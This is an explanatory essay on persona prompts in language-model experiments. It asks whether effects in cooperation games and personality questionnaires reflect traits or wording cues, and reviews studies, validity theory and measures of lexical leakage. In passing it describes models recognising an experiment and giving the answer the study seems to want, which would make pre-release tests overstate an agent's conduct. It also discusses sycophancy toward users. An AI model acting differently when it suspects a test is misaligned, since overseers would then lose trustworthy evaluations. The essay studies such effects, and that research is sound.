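# Telling trait effects from wording cues in persona experiments on language models

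## What a persona experiment measures and why its result is ambiguous

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In a persona experiment, a researcher gives the model a task preceded by a persona prompt, which tells it what kind of person or character to be, and compares its choices with those it makes without the prompt. If the choices differ, the researcher usually attributes the difference to the personality described. Some researchers run these experiments because they want models to stand in for human subjects. Others want to know how an agent with a given character will behave once people rely on it.

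The traits in these prompts usually come from the Big Five, which describes personality along five dimensions. Openness covers curiosity and a taste for novelty, conscientiousness covers organisation and self-discipline, extraversion covers sociability and assertiveness, and neuroticism covers a tendency towards unpleasant emotion. PsyPost's *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* describes agreeableness as covering compassion, cooperation, trust and concern for others. Cooperation is therefore part of what "agreeableness" means, and many persona experiments also measure it as an outcome.

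In studies of people, the scheme's broad structure recurs across questionnaires, observers and cultures, and people largely keep their rank relative to others on each trait through life, as *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026) notes. These findings do not automatically carry over to language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points to analyses in which the factor structure found in human answers fits models' answers to the same inventories poorly.

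### Questionnaires and games

Experimenters measure either the model's self-reports or its behaviour. In a self-report, the model answers a personality questionnaire about itself. For example, in *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) presented statements from the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire, and asked for a single number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In a behavioural task, the model plays a game or works through a decision problem rather than describing itself.

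The prisoner's dilemma is the most familiar of these tasks. Two players each choose to "cooperate" or "defect" without consulting each other. In the usual story, they are arrested robbers deciding whether to stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). If both cooperate, each gets a reward R. If both defect, each gets a lower payoff P. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the other player gets S, the sucker's payoff. The dilemma arises because T > R > P > S. If these payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, 1 rather than 0 against a defector). But if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have received by both cooperating.

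The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also describes a version of the game with caps. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Either of them would be happier still with two caps, and each decides whether to keep their cap or give it away. The structure is the same, but neither move is called "cooperate", so this version is useful to an experimenter who suspects that the word itself influences the model's choice.

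The Columbia Card Task measures willingness to take risks. The player sees 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards and what each kind of card is worth. UBC Sauder's *Columbia Card Task (CCT)* describes a version with one to three loss cards, in which a gain card adds 10, 20 or 30 points and a loss card subtracts 250, 500 or 750 and ends the round. In the "hot" version, players turn over one card at a time and see each result. Players of the "cold" version decide in advance how many cards to turn over. Han and colleagues used a prompt of this second kind, asking the model for one number from 0 to 32.

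The task has a best answer for a player who cares only about the average score. Suppose there is one loss card, each gain card adds 10 points, and the loss card takes away 250. After n safe cards, 31 − n gain cards and the loss card remain, so turning another card is worthwhile as long as 10 × (31 − n) exceeds 250, which is true for the first six cards. With a gain of 30, the same rule gives 23 cards. A persona prompt that changes how many cards the model turns therefore moves it towards or away from a known best number.

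### One sentence, four explanations

Suppose a model cooperates in 50 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, and in 85 of 100 when the sentence "You are warm and cooperative" precedes the game. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) summarises a study of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in which agreeableness led to cooperation in all three. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) gave GPT-3.5 roles such as "cooperative" and "selfish" before a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked whether the model could put such prompts into practice, which is a fair question about following a description. Treating such a result as evidence of a personality is more problematic.

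Some models cooperate so often without a persona that a friendly one can barely raise the rate, so a null result may mean only that the model was already near its ceiling. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen cooperated in every round with no persona, and Gemma and Falcon stayed above 87%, while people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Phi, at 28.0% and 50.0%, would suit the example better. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) attributes a similar ceiling to training that makes models cooperative, and reports large effects only from adjectives that discourage cooperation, such as "unkind, cold, harsh".

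Where the rise does occur, at least four explanations fit it.

- **A trait.** The sentence has put the model into a general state of warmth, and cooperation in this game is one of its many consequences.
- **An obeyed instruction.** The prompt contains "cooperative", the game offers a move called "cooperate", and the model treats the sentence as an order to pick that move.
- **A performed stereotype.** The model portrays a warm person as stories and common opinion portray one, including features that have nothing to do with cooperation.
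- **Recognition of the experiment.** A personality description followed by a textbook game looks like a psychology study, and the model supplies the result that such a study seems to want. Psychologists know the human version as a demand effect.

On the original game all four predict more cooperation. They differ once the experimenter changes something.

| Explanation | Same trait, described without "cooperative" | A different task where warmth matters | A question unrelated to warmth | The game disguised as ordinary work |
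|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Effect stays | Effect appears | No change | Effect stays |
| Obeyed instruction | Effect shrinks or goes | Effect appears only if an option matches the word | No change | Effect stays if an option still matches the word |
| Performed stereotype | Effect stays if the new words evoke the same character | Effect appears, often exaggerated | Answers shift to fit the character | Effect stays |
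| Recognition of the experiment | Effect stays if the purpose is still easy to guess | Effect appears if the purpose is easy to guess | Usually no change | Effect shrinks or goes |

No single column separates all four rows. For example, a reworded prompt that still works is evidence against the instruction reading but doesn't help choose among the other three. More than one explanation can also be true at once: an instruction might account for some of the 35 extra cooperative games and a stereotype for the rest. Experimenters should therefore expect to estimate how much each explanation contributes more often than they can settle on just one.

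### What counts as a trait effect

Here, a trait effect means a change in a model's choices that appears across many tasks, holds across different wordings, is confined to relevant choices, and occurs even when nothing indicates a test. Breadth and stability are evidence against the model obeying an instruction, selectivity is evidence against it following a stereotype, and a change that occurs without signs of a test is evidence against it recognising the experiment. This definition covers only behaviour, so a model could meet it without having anything inside that resembles a human personality.

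The standard comes from an older problem in psychology, which is how to tell whether a test measures the attribute it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety proneness, that a psychologist postulates in people and assumes a test reflects. Construct validity is the extent to which the whole body of evidence supports interpreting the test score as a reflection of that attribute.

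Their worked example has the same structure as the running one. Scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures ambition, a threat to the students' money should give a different result, and scores should correlate with vocational aims. Finding no correlation with vocational aims makes the ambition interpretation unlikely. On this account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawlike statements that relate it to other constructs and to things one can observe. Anyone who attributes "warmth" to a model therefore needs to list, preferably before the experiment, the choices that warmth should change and those it should not.

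Writing that list is difficult. Han and colleagues cite human research that links agreeableness with lower risk-taking, so a warm persona could change choices in the Columbia Card Task even though the task involves no other person. In people, personality does not consistently predict choices in the prisoner's dilemma. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* describes two human studies. One found that agreeableness predicted cooperation in a repeated game. The other found that personality predicted choices only when players had real incentives, and that the relevant traits were low neuroticism and high openness. A model can't spend the points it wins, so its games more closely resemble the hypothetical version, in which personality did not predict people's choices.

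Cronbach and Meehl also warned against agreement that is too good. Intelligence-test items should correlate with a child's age, but an item that correlated .95 with age would be suspect. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) reports a correlation of .55 between the agreeableness score assigned to simulated agents and how often they cooperated, and presents this as support for its model's validity. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours in people rarely exceed about .20. The comparison is rough, because averaging over many rounds raises a correlation and assigned scores may spread more widely than human ones. Still, one would expect a correlation much higher than the human one if the prompt gives away the answer, and the .55 could result from either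 that or a trait.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned the general idea into a procedure. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not agree too much. A researcher needs both because every test mixes a trait with a method, so scores can correlate merely because they share a method. In one data set that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates mostly reflected the rating method. Ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated .74, while ratings for courtesy correlated .13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

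Researchers now apply the same test to model personas. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports 360 such comparisons on one data set. Two methods of measuring the same facet of personality agreed better than chance in 99% of them. That agreement exceeded the correlation with other facets measured by the same method in only 71%, and 68% met all of the study's criteria. The measures nearly always converged, and many of the failures came in discriminating one trait from its neighbours. In the running example, breadth and stability are tests of convergence across tasks and wordings, and selectivity is a test of discrimination.

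### Why a passed manipulation check settles little

Many experimenters add a manipulation check to test whether the model picked up the persona. Usually they give the model a personality questionnaire or ask it about the persona. Suppose the model in the example now scores higher on agreeableness. It may have a working trait, but it could also be following the word "cooperative", speaking in character, or recognizing a study of personality. Passing the check therefore does little to distinguish these four explanations, although failing it suggests that the model never picked up the persona.

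Han and colleagues showed that a persona can change a model's self-reported traits, which serve as the check, far more than its behaviour. They gave twelve models agreeable personas, in three sentence frames from earlier research, and then used logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether the persona had been in the prompt. For self-reported agreeableness, the coefficients were roughly 3.6 to 4.4. Even at the low end, a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds that the persona was present by about 37. The behavioural measure was sycophancy, meaning whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after reading a user's contrary opinion. Its coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, which multiplies the odds by at most 1.4. A second persona, built from words such as "disciplined" and "focused", raised self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable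 effect on the Columbia Card Task.

These null results show that a persona can pass its check by a wide margin and still barely change the measured choices. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case with coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores but does not improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of how well they think. The personas may still have produced a trait, because sycophancy is one narrow behaviour, and broad traits predict narrow behaviours weakly in people too.

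Where the check is placed also matters. Kocielnik and colleagues asked eleven models about their intentions towards a specific behaviour and then tested that behaviour. For sycophancy, intention and behaviour correlated .47 when both were measured in the same conversation and −.07 when measured in separate ones. An experimenter who gives the questionnaire before the game in the same conversation adds another cue.

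### What it means for a deployed agent

A company might begin the instructions for its refund agent with "You are warm and cooperative". If the sentence produces a trait effect, the company can expect patience and fair dealing in situations that nobody tested. If the model is only responding to the word "cooperative", the effect may vanish where no option looks like cooperation, and it may be far too strong where a dishonest customer asks the agent to "cooperate". *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* raises this concern about exploitation. If the sentence evokes a stereotype, it would also have side effects, such as softer answers to factual questions about the refund policy. And if the model was responding to signs that it was in an experiment, the company's tests before release would overstate how well the agent treats customers.

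Asking the agent about itself will not reveal which of these the company has. Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 character descriptions on their eleven models, with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The descriptions made self-reports steadier in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they did not create a reliable link between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lacked one. The company would do better to test the agent's refund decisions in conversations that contain no questionnaire and resemble those its customers will have.

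## The view that a persona prompt gives the model a working trait

Some researchers hold that a good persona prompt gives a model a general tendency that shapes what it writes and chooses in many situations, rather than only telling it which answer to give. They do not usually mean that the model has feelings or a self. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) calls what it measures "synthetic" personality, and *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) calls it "statistical mimicry". Yet Qiu also attributes the models' choices in games to "stable intrinsic priors", and Serapio-García and colleagues write of "latent" personality levels that show up in later tasks. On this view, an experimenter can set the tendency, measure it, and use it to predict the model's later behavior.

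### Setting a trait with adjectives

Serapio-García and colleagues, who published a journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, make the most developed case for this view. They started with psychologist Lewis Goldberg's list of 70 adjectives, opposite pairs such as "silent"/"talkative" that mark the low and high ends of the Big Five traits. They matched these to the 30 narrower facets that their main questionnaire measures. A psychometrician wrote adjectives for the facets that had none, which brought the list to 104. The pairs for agreeableness include "unkind"/"kind", "selfish"/"unselfish", and "uncooperative"/"cooperative".

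Intensity words then set the trait to one of nine levels, from "extremely uncooperative" through "a bit uncooperative" and "neither uncooperative nor cooperative" up to "extremely cooperative". Every adjective for the trait takes the same level. The researchers combined each description with one of 50 short biographies ("I like to garden") and told the model to "respond in a way that matches this description".

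The researchers gave questionnaires to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, and tried to set trait levels in 12 of them. All 12 were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests. Models without that training gave very inconsistent answers. In PaLM 62B, scores on two questionnaires for the same traits had an average correlation of .05, compared with .87 in its instruction-tuned version.

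Scores followed the prompts closely. In 11 of the 12 models, the average rank correlation between the prompted level and the questionnaire score was at least .80, where 1 would mean that scores always rose with the level. For agreeableness in GPT-4o, the correlation was .96, and the median score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.66 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores moved much less in small models. Even in GPT-4o, the gap between the lowest and highest agreeableness medians fell from 3.59 to 2.44 when the prompt set all five traits at once. These are all older models, and control improved with size, so people who hold this view would expect a current model to do at least as well.

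The prompt, however, overlaps heavily with the questionnaire. The researchers chose adjectives to cover the questionnaire's own facets, one of which is called "Cooperation", and took the intensity words from the kind of rating scale used in questionnaires. A model that reads "I'm extremely cooperative" and then rates the statement "I value cooperation over competition" can get the expected answer by matching words. This is lexical leakage, in which the persona text gives away the answer because it overlaps with the outcome in wording or meaning. It could account for most of these correlations.

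Serapio-García also warns, in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and then behave aggressively in a real task. The team therefore checked whether the prompted traits appeared in free text. The largest model tested from each of four families wrote social media updates from the same 2,250 descriptions, and a separate program, trained on people's real updates, rated the personality in them. For agreeableness, the rank correlation between the prompted level and the rating ranged from .77 to .89 across the four models. The correlation between questionnaire scores and text ratings averaged .67 over all five traits, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

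This is better evidence than the questionnaires, but it is still confounded. The prompt asked for updates that "reflect the person's character and description", so the model was told to display the trait. The same adjectives also shaped both the questionnaire score and the text, which would raise their correlation above the human figure whether or not there is a trait. The researchers hoped that writing about work, family and television would keep models from reusing the adjectives. Their published samples, which they picked for high ratings, only partly bear this out. A highly agreeable character calls her mother "the most moral person I know" and praises honesty, and both "moral" and "honest" are on the adjective list. But a character with very low conscientiousness wakes from a four-hour nap, plays video games all day and mentions that his mother wants him out of the house. In that sample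 the model describes lazy and irresponsible behavior without using those words, as the view predicts.

### What the prompts did in cooperation games

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (2026), Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, 100 times in each condition. The opponents were five fixed programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, and "grim trigger", which always defects once the other player has defected. The researchers gave each model a Big Five questionnaire 20 times, then put its average scores into its prompt with a sentence explaining each. In a further experiment, they changed one trait score at a time to 1 or 5.

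Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. When the researchers set it to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated in 0% of rounds against every opponent, including the one that always cooperates. The other traits made little difference, apart from a weaker effect of extraversion in GPT-3.5-turbo. The moves in the game were "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the prompt described a model with an agreeableness of 1 as "highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest" and one with an agreeableness of 5 as "highly cooperative and trusting".

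Raising agreeableness to 5 had less effect than lowering it to 1, probably because of how the prompts were worded. All three models had scored about 4.25 on their own, so their prompts already described them as "generally cooperative and trusting". Raising the score to 5 changed little more than "generally" to "highly", while lowering it to 1 reversed the meaning. The original sentence stayed in the prompt whenever the researchers varied another trait, so the weak effects of the other four traits were measured with a prompt that already described the model as cooperative.

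With high agreeableness, GPT-5 still held back cooperation from the opponent that always defects. A cooperative person might do the same, but a model that took "cooperative" as an order to always make one move would not. Its play with low agreeableness looks less like a trait. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, a player who always defects earns 14 points (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine), while one who always cooperates earns 30. A self-interested player who understood the game would therefore cooperate until near the end, especially if told, as the model was, to collect as many points as possible. The trait reading could still hold if the model was acting on the word "competitive", since the defector finishes ahead of tit for tat by 14 points to 9, but the experiment does not show which word the model acted on.

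Qiu used the Myers-Briggs typology, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or distinctions. Each copy of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, had a type, and every possible pairing played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma ten times. "Feeling" types, which the scheme describes as guided by people and values, cooperated in 76.4% of rounds, compared with 21.7% for "thinking" types, which it describes as guided by logic. The other three distinctions had little effect. Introverts, for instance, cooperated in 51.8% of rounds and extraverts in 46.2%.

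Some of Qiu's descriptions come close to naming the outcome. Three of the eight Feeling types "Value harmony and cooperation", while one Thinking type is "rarely swayed by emotions". But the other five Feeling descriptions do not contain the word "cooperation", and all eight Feeling types cooperated more than any Thinking type. The gap also remained when Qiu gave only the name of the type, when official Myers-Briggs descriptions replaced the originals, and in two games with different incentives. In one of those, the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation pays each player more than defecting against a cooperator. I think these results are the best evidence for a trait among the game studies, because matching a single word cannot explain them.

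Qiu's study does not show how far each persona moved the model from its default. Without any personality information, the model cooperated in only 7.4% of rounds, so even the Thinking personas appear to have raised cooperation threefold, which is odd for descriptions of an unemotional logician. Part of the increase may come from their opponents, since Thinking personas played about half their games against cooperative Feeling personas, while the model without a persona played against copies of itself.

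*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* used life stories instead of trait labels. Four small and medium-sized open models each played 20 Portuguese characters in 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, talking before each choice. Beatriz "believes the best in people, forgives easily", while Pedro sells cars and is "always profit focused". Miguel "refuses to exploit anyone, even at personal cost", which is almost an instruction to split. Both sides split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one side exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The characters that the researchers had grouped as trusting or dutiful split most reliably.

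The model mattered a great deal here, since phi4 and Ministral chose to split in nearly every session whichever character they had. A detached philosophy student and an economics student who loves risk were among the most frequent exploiters, although their descriptions do not mention how they treat others. A trait view can explain this as a preference for high stakes showing up in a new setting. However, these are only two characters, and stealing also offers the highest possible payoff, which the risk-taker's story says he prefers. Every session had a persona, so there is no default to compare with, and the prompt told models to "decide based on who you are, not what seems fair".

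Researchers have also steered models towards agreeableness by altering their internal activations, and *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) reports a similar rise in cooperation and exploitability.

### Why trait words might produce traits

To understand the word "trusting" is largely to know what trusting people do, such as lending money without a contract or assuming that a late friend has a good reason. If a model has this knowledge and takes the word as a description of itself, it should act accordingly in situations that the prompt never mentions. Serapio-García and colleagues propose something close to this. They hypothesise that the abilities behind instruction-following and language understanding also let models emulate personality, which would explain why models without instruction tuning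 did so badly. An early simulation in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2023) also fits the idea. A language model turned short personality descriptions into strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Descriptions that scored higher spread through the population, and the words in the surviving descriptions matched how the agents that carried them played. Still, a model that knows what a trusting person would do may not do it, because it also has to recognise that a situation calls for trust when nothing in it uses the word.

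Defenders of this view have a good answer to the complaint that trait words contaminate the experiment. Psychologists first identified the traits by studying words. The lexical hypothesis holds that people have coined words for the differences in character that matter to them, and Goldberg's adjectives reproduce the Big Five when people rate themselves or others on them. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) uses the same adjectives on the grounds that each is a typical marker of its trait, so a short string of them captures most of the trait. On this argument, removing "cooperative" from a description of agreeableness removes part of the trait.

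I think this is right about what agreeableness means, but it leaves the causal question open. People rate a colleague as cooperative after seeing how the colleague behaves, whereas a persona prompt gives the adjective before the model has done anything. Goldberg's ratings show that humble and sympathetic people also tend to be cooperative, but not that a model told only that it is humble and sympathetic will start to cooperate. An experimenter could easily test this.

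Graded questionnaire scores do not rule out that the model is simply following a command. Nine prompted levels gave scores in nearly the right order, which is taken as evidence of a trait because a tendency can be weak or strong, while a command is either obeyed or not. But "be a bit cooperative" is also a command, and a model can follow it on a five-point questionnaire by choosing a moderate answer. A game with two moves has no moderate option, so a cooperation rate that rose step by step with the prompted level would be more convincing. Sakai and colleagues tested only the two extremes and each model's own average.

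### When following an instruction amounts to having a disposition

Those who hold this view can grant that the model is following an instruction and still maintain that it has the trait. Calling someone patient describes how they would behave across a range of trying situations, not how they came to be that way. Suppose a short-tempered teacher resolves to be patient and manages it with slow pupils, rude parents and broken photocopiers. She is following a rule she gave herself, but it would be strange to deny that she has become patient. Similarly, glass is fragile because of how its molecules bond, and this explanation doesn't make it any less fragile. An instruction could likewise be the mechanism that gives a model a disposition.

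If this is correct, "trait" and "obeyed instruction" are competing explanations only when the instruction is narrow. A model that interprets "You are warm and cooperative" as "choose the move called cooperate" has no general disposition. A model that interprets it as "treat people as a warm person would", and works out what that requires in each new case, may well have such a disposition. The two models would behave differently when the word and the trait favor different actions. If another firm's agent proposes to "cooperate" by overcharging a customer, the first model would agree and the second would refuse.

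The definition of a trait effect used here does not require permanence, so a disposition can count as one even if it disappears when someone deletes the persona sentence. Human character persists for years, but a deployed model usually keeps its instructions for as long as it does the job. It is harder to show that the disposition is broad. Any behaviour looks like a disposition if one counts only the situations in which it occurred, and the three game studies cover a small family of games in which the prompt told the model to play in character.

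### What the view has to predict

The trait view wins if predictions like these hold.

1. Sakai and colleagues' agreeableness effect stays about the same size when the description drops "cooperative" and "competitive" and the game's moves have neutral names.
2. A description of agreeableness changes behaviour in work that looks nothing like a cooperation game, such as how an agent credits a colleague's contribution or handles a customer's honest mistake.
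3. Cooperation rises in steps across the nine levels, and a more agreeable model needs a larger temptation before it defects.
4. Arithmetic and factual answers stay where they were, compared with an equally long prompt that carries no trait.
5. The effect appears in ordinary work, without the reminder to act in character that all three game studies included.

The view could still hold if the effect were somewhat smaller on each of these. It would be seriously weakened if the first two both failed, because the remaining effect would be a response to particular words in particular games.

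## The view that the persona text acts as an instruction

The rival view is that most of these effects are responses to particular words. On this view, the model treats the persona sentence like any other request. It picks the available answer that best fits the text and behaves as usual where none fits. Instruction tuning trains models to do this, which would explain why Serapio-García and colleagues got inconsistent questionnaire answers from models that had not been instruction-tuned.

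The view can also explain why GPT-5 stopped cooperating with an opponent that always defects. Sakai and colleagues described the model as highly cooperative in the prompt but also told it to earn as many points as possible, and cooperating with that opponent earns none. A model following both instructions might well cooperate only when doing so earns points.

This explanation only works if the persona text reveals the expected answer. The view is therefore only as strong as the lexical leakage in a given experiment, which is not always as obvious as the word "cooperative".

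### How a persona can contain the answer

In the plainest case, the persona describes the behavior being measured. One of Phelps and Russell's prompts for the prisoner's dilemma begins "You are a helpful and cooperative individual", and they measured how often the model cooperated.

A near-synonym of "cooperate" can also act as an instruction. Two other prompts in that group describe a negotiator skilled at "fostering collaboration" and a community organiser who believes in "the power of collective action". Neither contains the word "cooperate", but most readers could easily tell which move the experimenter expects. Such phrases may also affect the model's choice through word association alone, without the model following an instruction. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) documents cases where associations with a word in the prompt appear in unrelated parts of the output,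 as when a man who likes yellow becomes a school bus driver.

Some personas state a motive that determines the choice once the model has seen the payoffs. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) used personas such as "You only care about your own payoff" and had models choose between two divisions of money. In one game, "Left" gives the chooser 600 and the other person 400, while "Right" gives them 300 and 700. The self-interested persona shares no words with "Left", but it implies that choice because 600 is more than 300. A persona that cares only about fairness also implies "Left", where the gap is 200 instead of 400. One that cares only about the total doesn't determine a choice, because both options add up to 1,000.

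*Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) gave models similar texts, including a preference to "maximize the joint income", and scored their choices for accuracy. That score makes sense for a study of rationality, but a choice can be accurate only if the text determines which choice is right, and then the text is acting as an instruction.

Finally, a persona can copy a questionnaire item almost word for word. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models write character descriptions from questionnaire answers and then fill in the same questionnaire in character. In one description, Alex "rarely stays in the background during social occasions". The corresponding questionnaire item is "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?", so the model can answer it by comparing the two sentences.

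Some methods for inducing personality have this overlap built in. *SAC* (2025) took its trait phrases partly from established personality inventories, then tested the result with 163 inventory questions about the same sixteen traits. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) started from prompts of the form "You are a/an X person" and measured the effect with statements such as "You love to help others". In the fullest version of the method, GPT-3.5 expanded a few trait keywords into a description of such a person. That description raised the model's agreeableness score from 3.58 to the maximum of 5.00, with a standard deviation of zero, which means the model gave the most agreeable answer to every item, even when that answer was "very inaccurate". People's answers to the agreeableness items have an average standard deviation of 1.02, so the model's answers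 look more like the result of inferring how each item is scored than like those of an agreeable person.

In the same study, the model also wrote short essays, which gave it less wording to copy. Asked how it would react to a housemate who had repainted its bedroom without asking, the agreeable version wrote of "understanding and appreciation for her thoughtfulness". The instruction view can explain that answer only if leakage is defined broadly.

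### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure counts shared words. The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct content words that two texts share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The persona "You are warm and cooperative" reduces to {warm, cooperate} if function words such as "and" and "other" are dropped and "cooperative" and "cooperate" are treated as forms of one word. The answer option "Cooperate with the other player" reduces to {cooperate, player}. The two share one of three distinct words, so the index is 1/3. For the option "Defect against the other player", it is 0/4, or 0. The experimenter should look mainly at the difference between the options, since an overlap common to both would not favour either.

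The index is crude. If a program treats "cooperative" and "cooperate" as separate words, the score of .33 drops to 0. Longer personas also lower the index, even when the cue is just as plain. Phelps and Russell's full sentence about the cooperative individual has eleven content words, which lowers the index for the same option to 1/12, or .08. The index also doesn't account for negation. The description of Alex shares "background", "social" and "occasions" with the questionnaire item, but the answer that fits Alex is "no".

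Sentence embeddings can be used to detect near-synonyms. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. "Fostering collaboration" should therefore have a high cosine with "cooperate". However, opposites such as "kind" and "unkind" can also get similar lists because they occur in similar sentences.

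Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested how far this kind of matching can go without any language model choosing the answers. They hid some of each person's answers in two surveys of attitudes to new vehicles, then tried to predict the hidden answers. Their simple program wrote each possible answer as a sentence and picked the one closest in meaning to something the person had already said. On a survey about automated vehicles, three language models always did better than the program. On a survey about light electric vehicles, their advantage was smaller, and it disappeared when only about a fifth of the answers were known. So language models usually do more than match meanings, but they may do little more when they have little information. A one-sentence persona gives them less information than the roughly four known answers in that condition.

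The third method is to show a rater, or another model, the persona and the answer options, and ask which option the persona is supposed to produce. With two options, chance accuracy is 50%. This method can catch every form of leakage described above, including motives that determine the action. Even simple word-based classifiers identify single traits in people's writing with 60–80% accuracy, according to *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026).

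A rater's correct guess is ambiguous because anyone who understands warm people can predict what they will do. An experimenter could ask the rater to guess twice, first from only the names of the options and then from the full game. A rater who succeeds from the names alone is matching words, while one who succeeds only after reading the game has to work out what the situation calls for, as a model with a trait would also have to do.

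Some researchers make a similar judgement by hand when they design personas. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) avoids explicit directions about behaviour because they "would make transfer trivial", and lists the action that each persona's description most directly implies. The list matters because, according to earlier research summarised in *Consistent but Biased* (2026), the persona effects that carry over from one story to another come from descriptions whose words map onto actions.

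### What happens when the questionnaire hides its purpose

The most thorough test of leakage concerns the outcome measure. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, studied eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. They gave the models 44-item and 10-item questionnaires on the Big Five (BFI-44 and BFI-10), and 40-item and 21-item questionnaires on ten basic human values such as power, tradition and benevolence (PVQ-40 and PVQ-21).

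Song and colleagues compared the answers with a measure of how the models reply to users. The measure used 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it. Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each model would produce each reply, and used these probabilities to build a profile of the model's traits and values.

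The questionnaires and the replies gave different profiles of a model's traits and values. The long and short questionnaires ranked these in similar orders, with average rank correlations of .77 for the Big Five and .74 for values. The correlations between the long questionnaires and the replies were only .26 and .31.

To find out why, the researchers asked the models whether each item measured a given trait or value. The models could usually tell with questionnaire items but almost never with realistic queries and replies. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true matches the model found, and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over seven models (the eighth often gave no answer), F1 ranged from .69 to .83 across the four questionnaires. A model that always said "yes" would score only about .18 on the PVQ-40 and .33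 on the BFI-44. For the realistic queries and replies, average F1 was .09.

Evidence that a model recognises an item's purpose does not show that it uses this knowledge when it answers. Song and colleagues therefore rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", and "Likes to cooperate with others" became "would rather split the work and share the credit than keep both to themselves".

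They then measured how far a model's answers still grouped by trait, using eta-squared (η²). This is the share of all the variation in item scores that lies between groups of items:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation

Suppose a model scores 5 and 4 on two agreeableness items and 2 and 1 on two neuroticism items. The overall average is 3, and the squared distances from it add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. If each score were replaced by the average for its trait (4.5 or 1.5), the squared distances would add up to 4 × 2.25 = 9. Eta-squared is therefore 9/10, or .90, which means that the trait an item measures accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Grouping items at random also gives a value above zero, on average (K − 1)/(N − 1) for K groups and N items, which is .093 for the BFI-44 and .231 for the PVQ-40.

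| | Original items | Rewritten items | Expected by chance | Models in which it fell | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 (Big Five) | .492 | .241 | .093 | 8 of 8 | .004 |
| PVQ-40 (values) | .526 | .432 | .231 | 5 of 8 | .078 |

Once the chance level is subtracted, the rewriting removed a little over 60% of the trait structure in the BFI-44 and about a third of the value structure in the PVQ-40. The BFI-44 result is clear, but the PVQ-40 drop is not statistically significant at the .05 level, and the value structure became stronger in three of the eight models.

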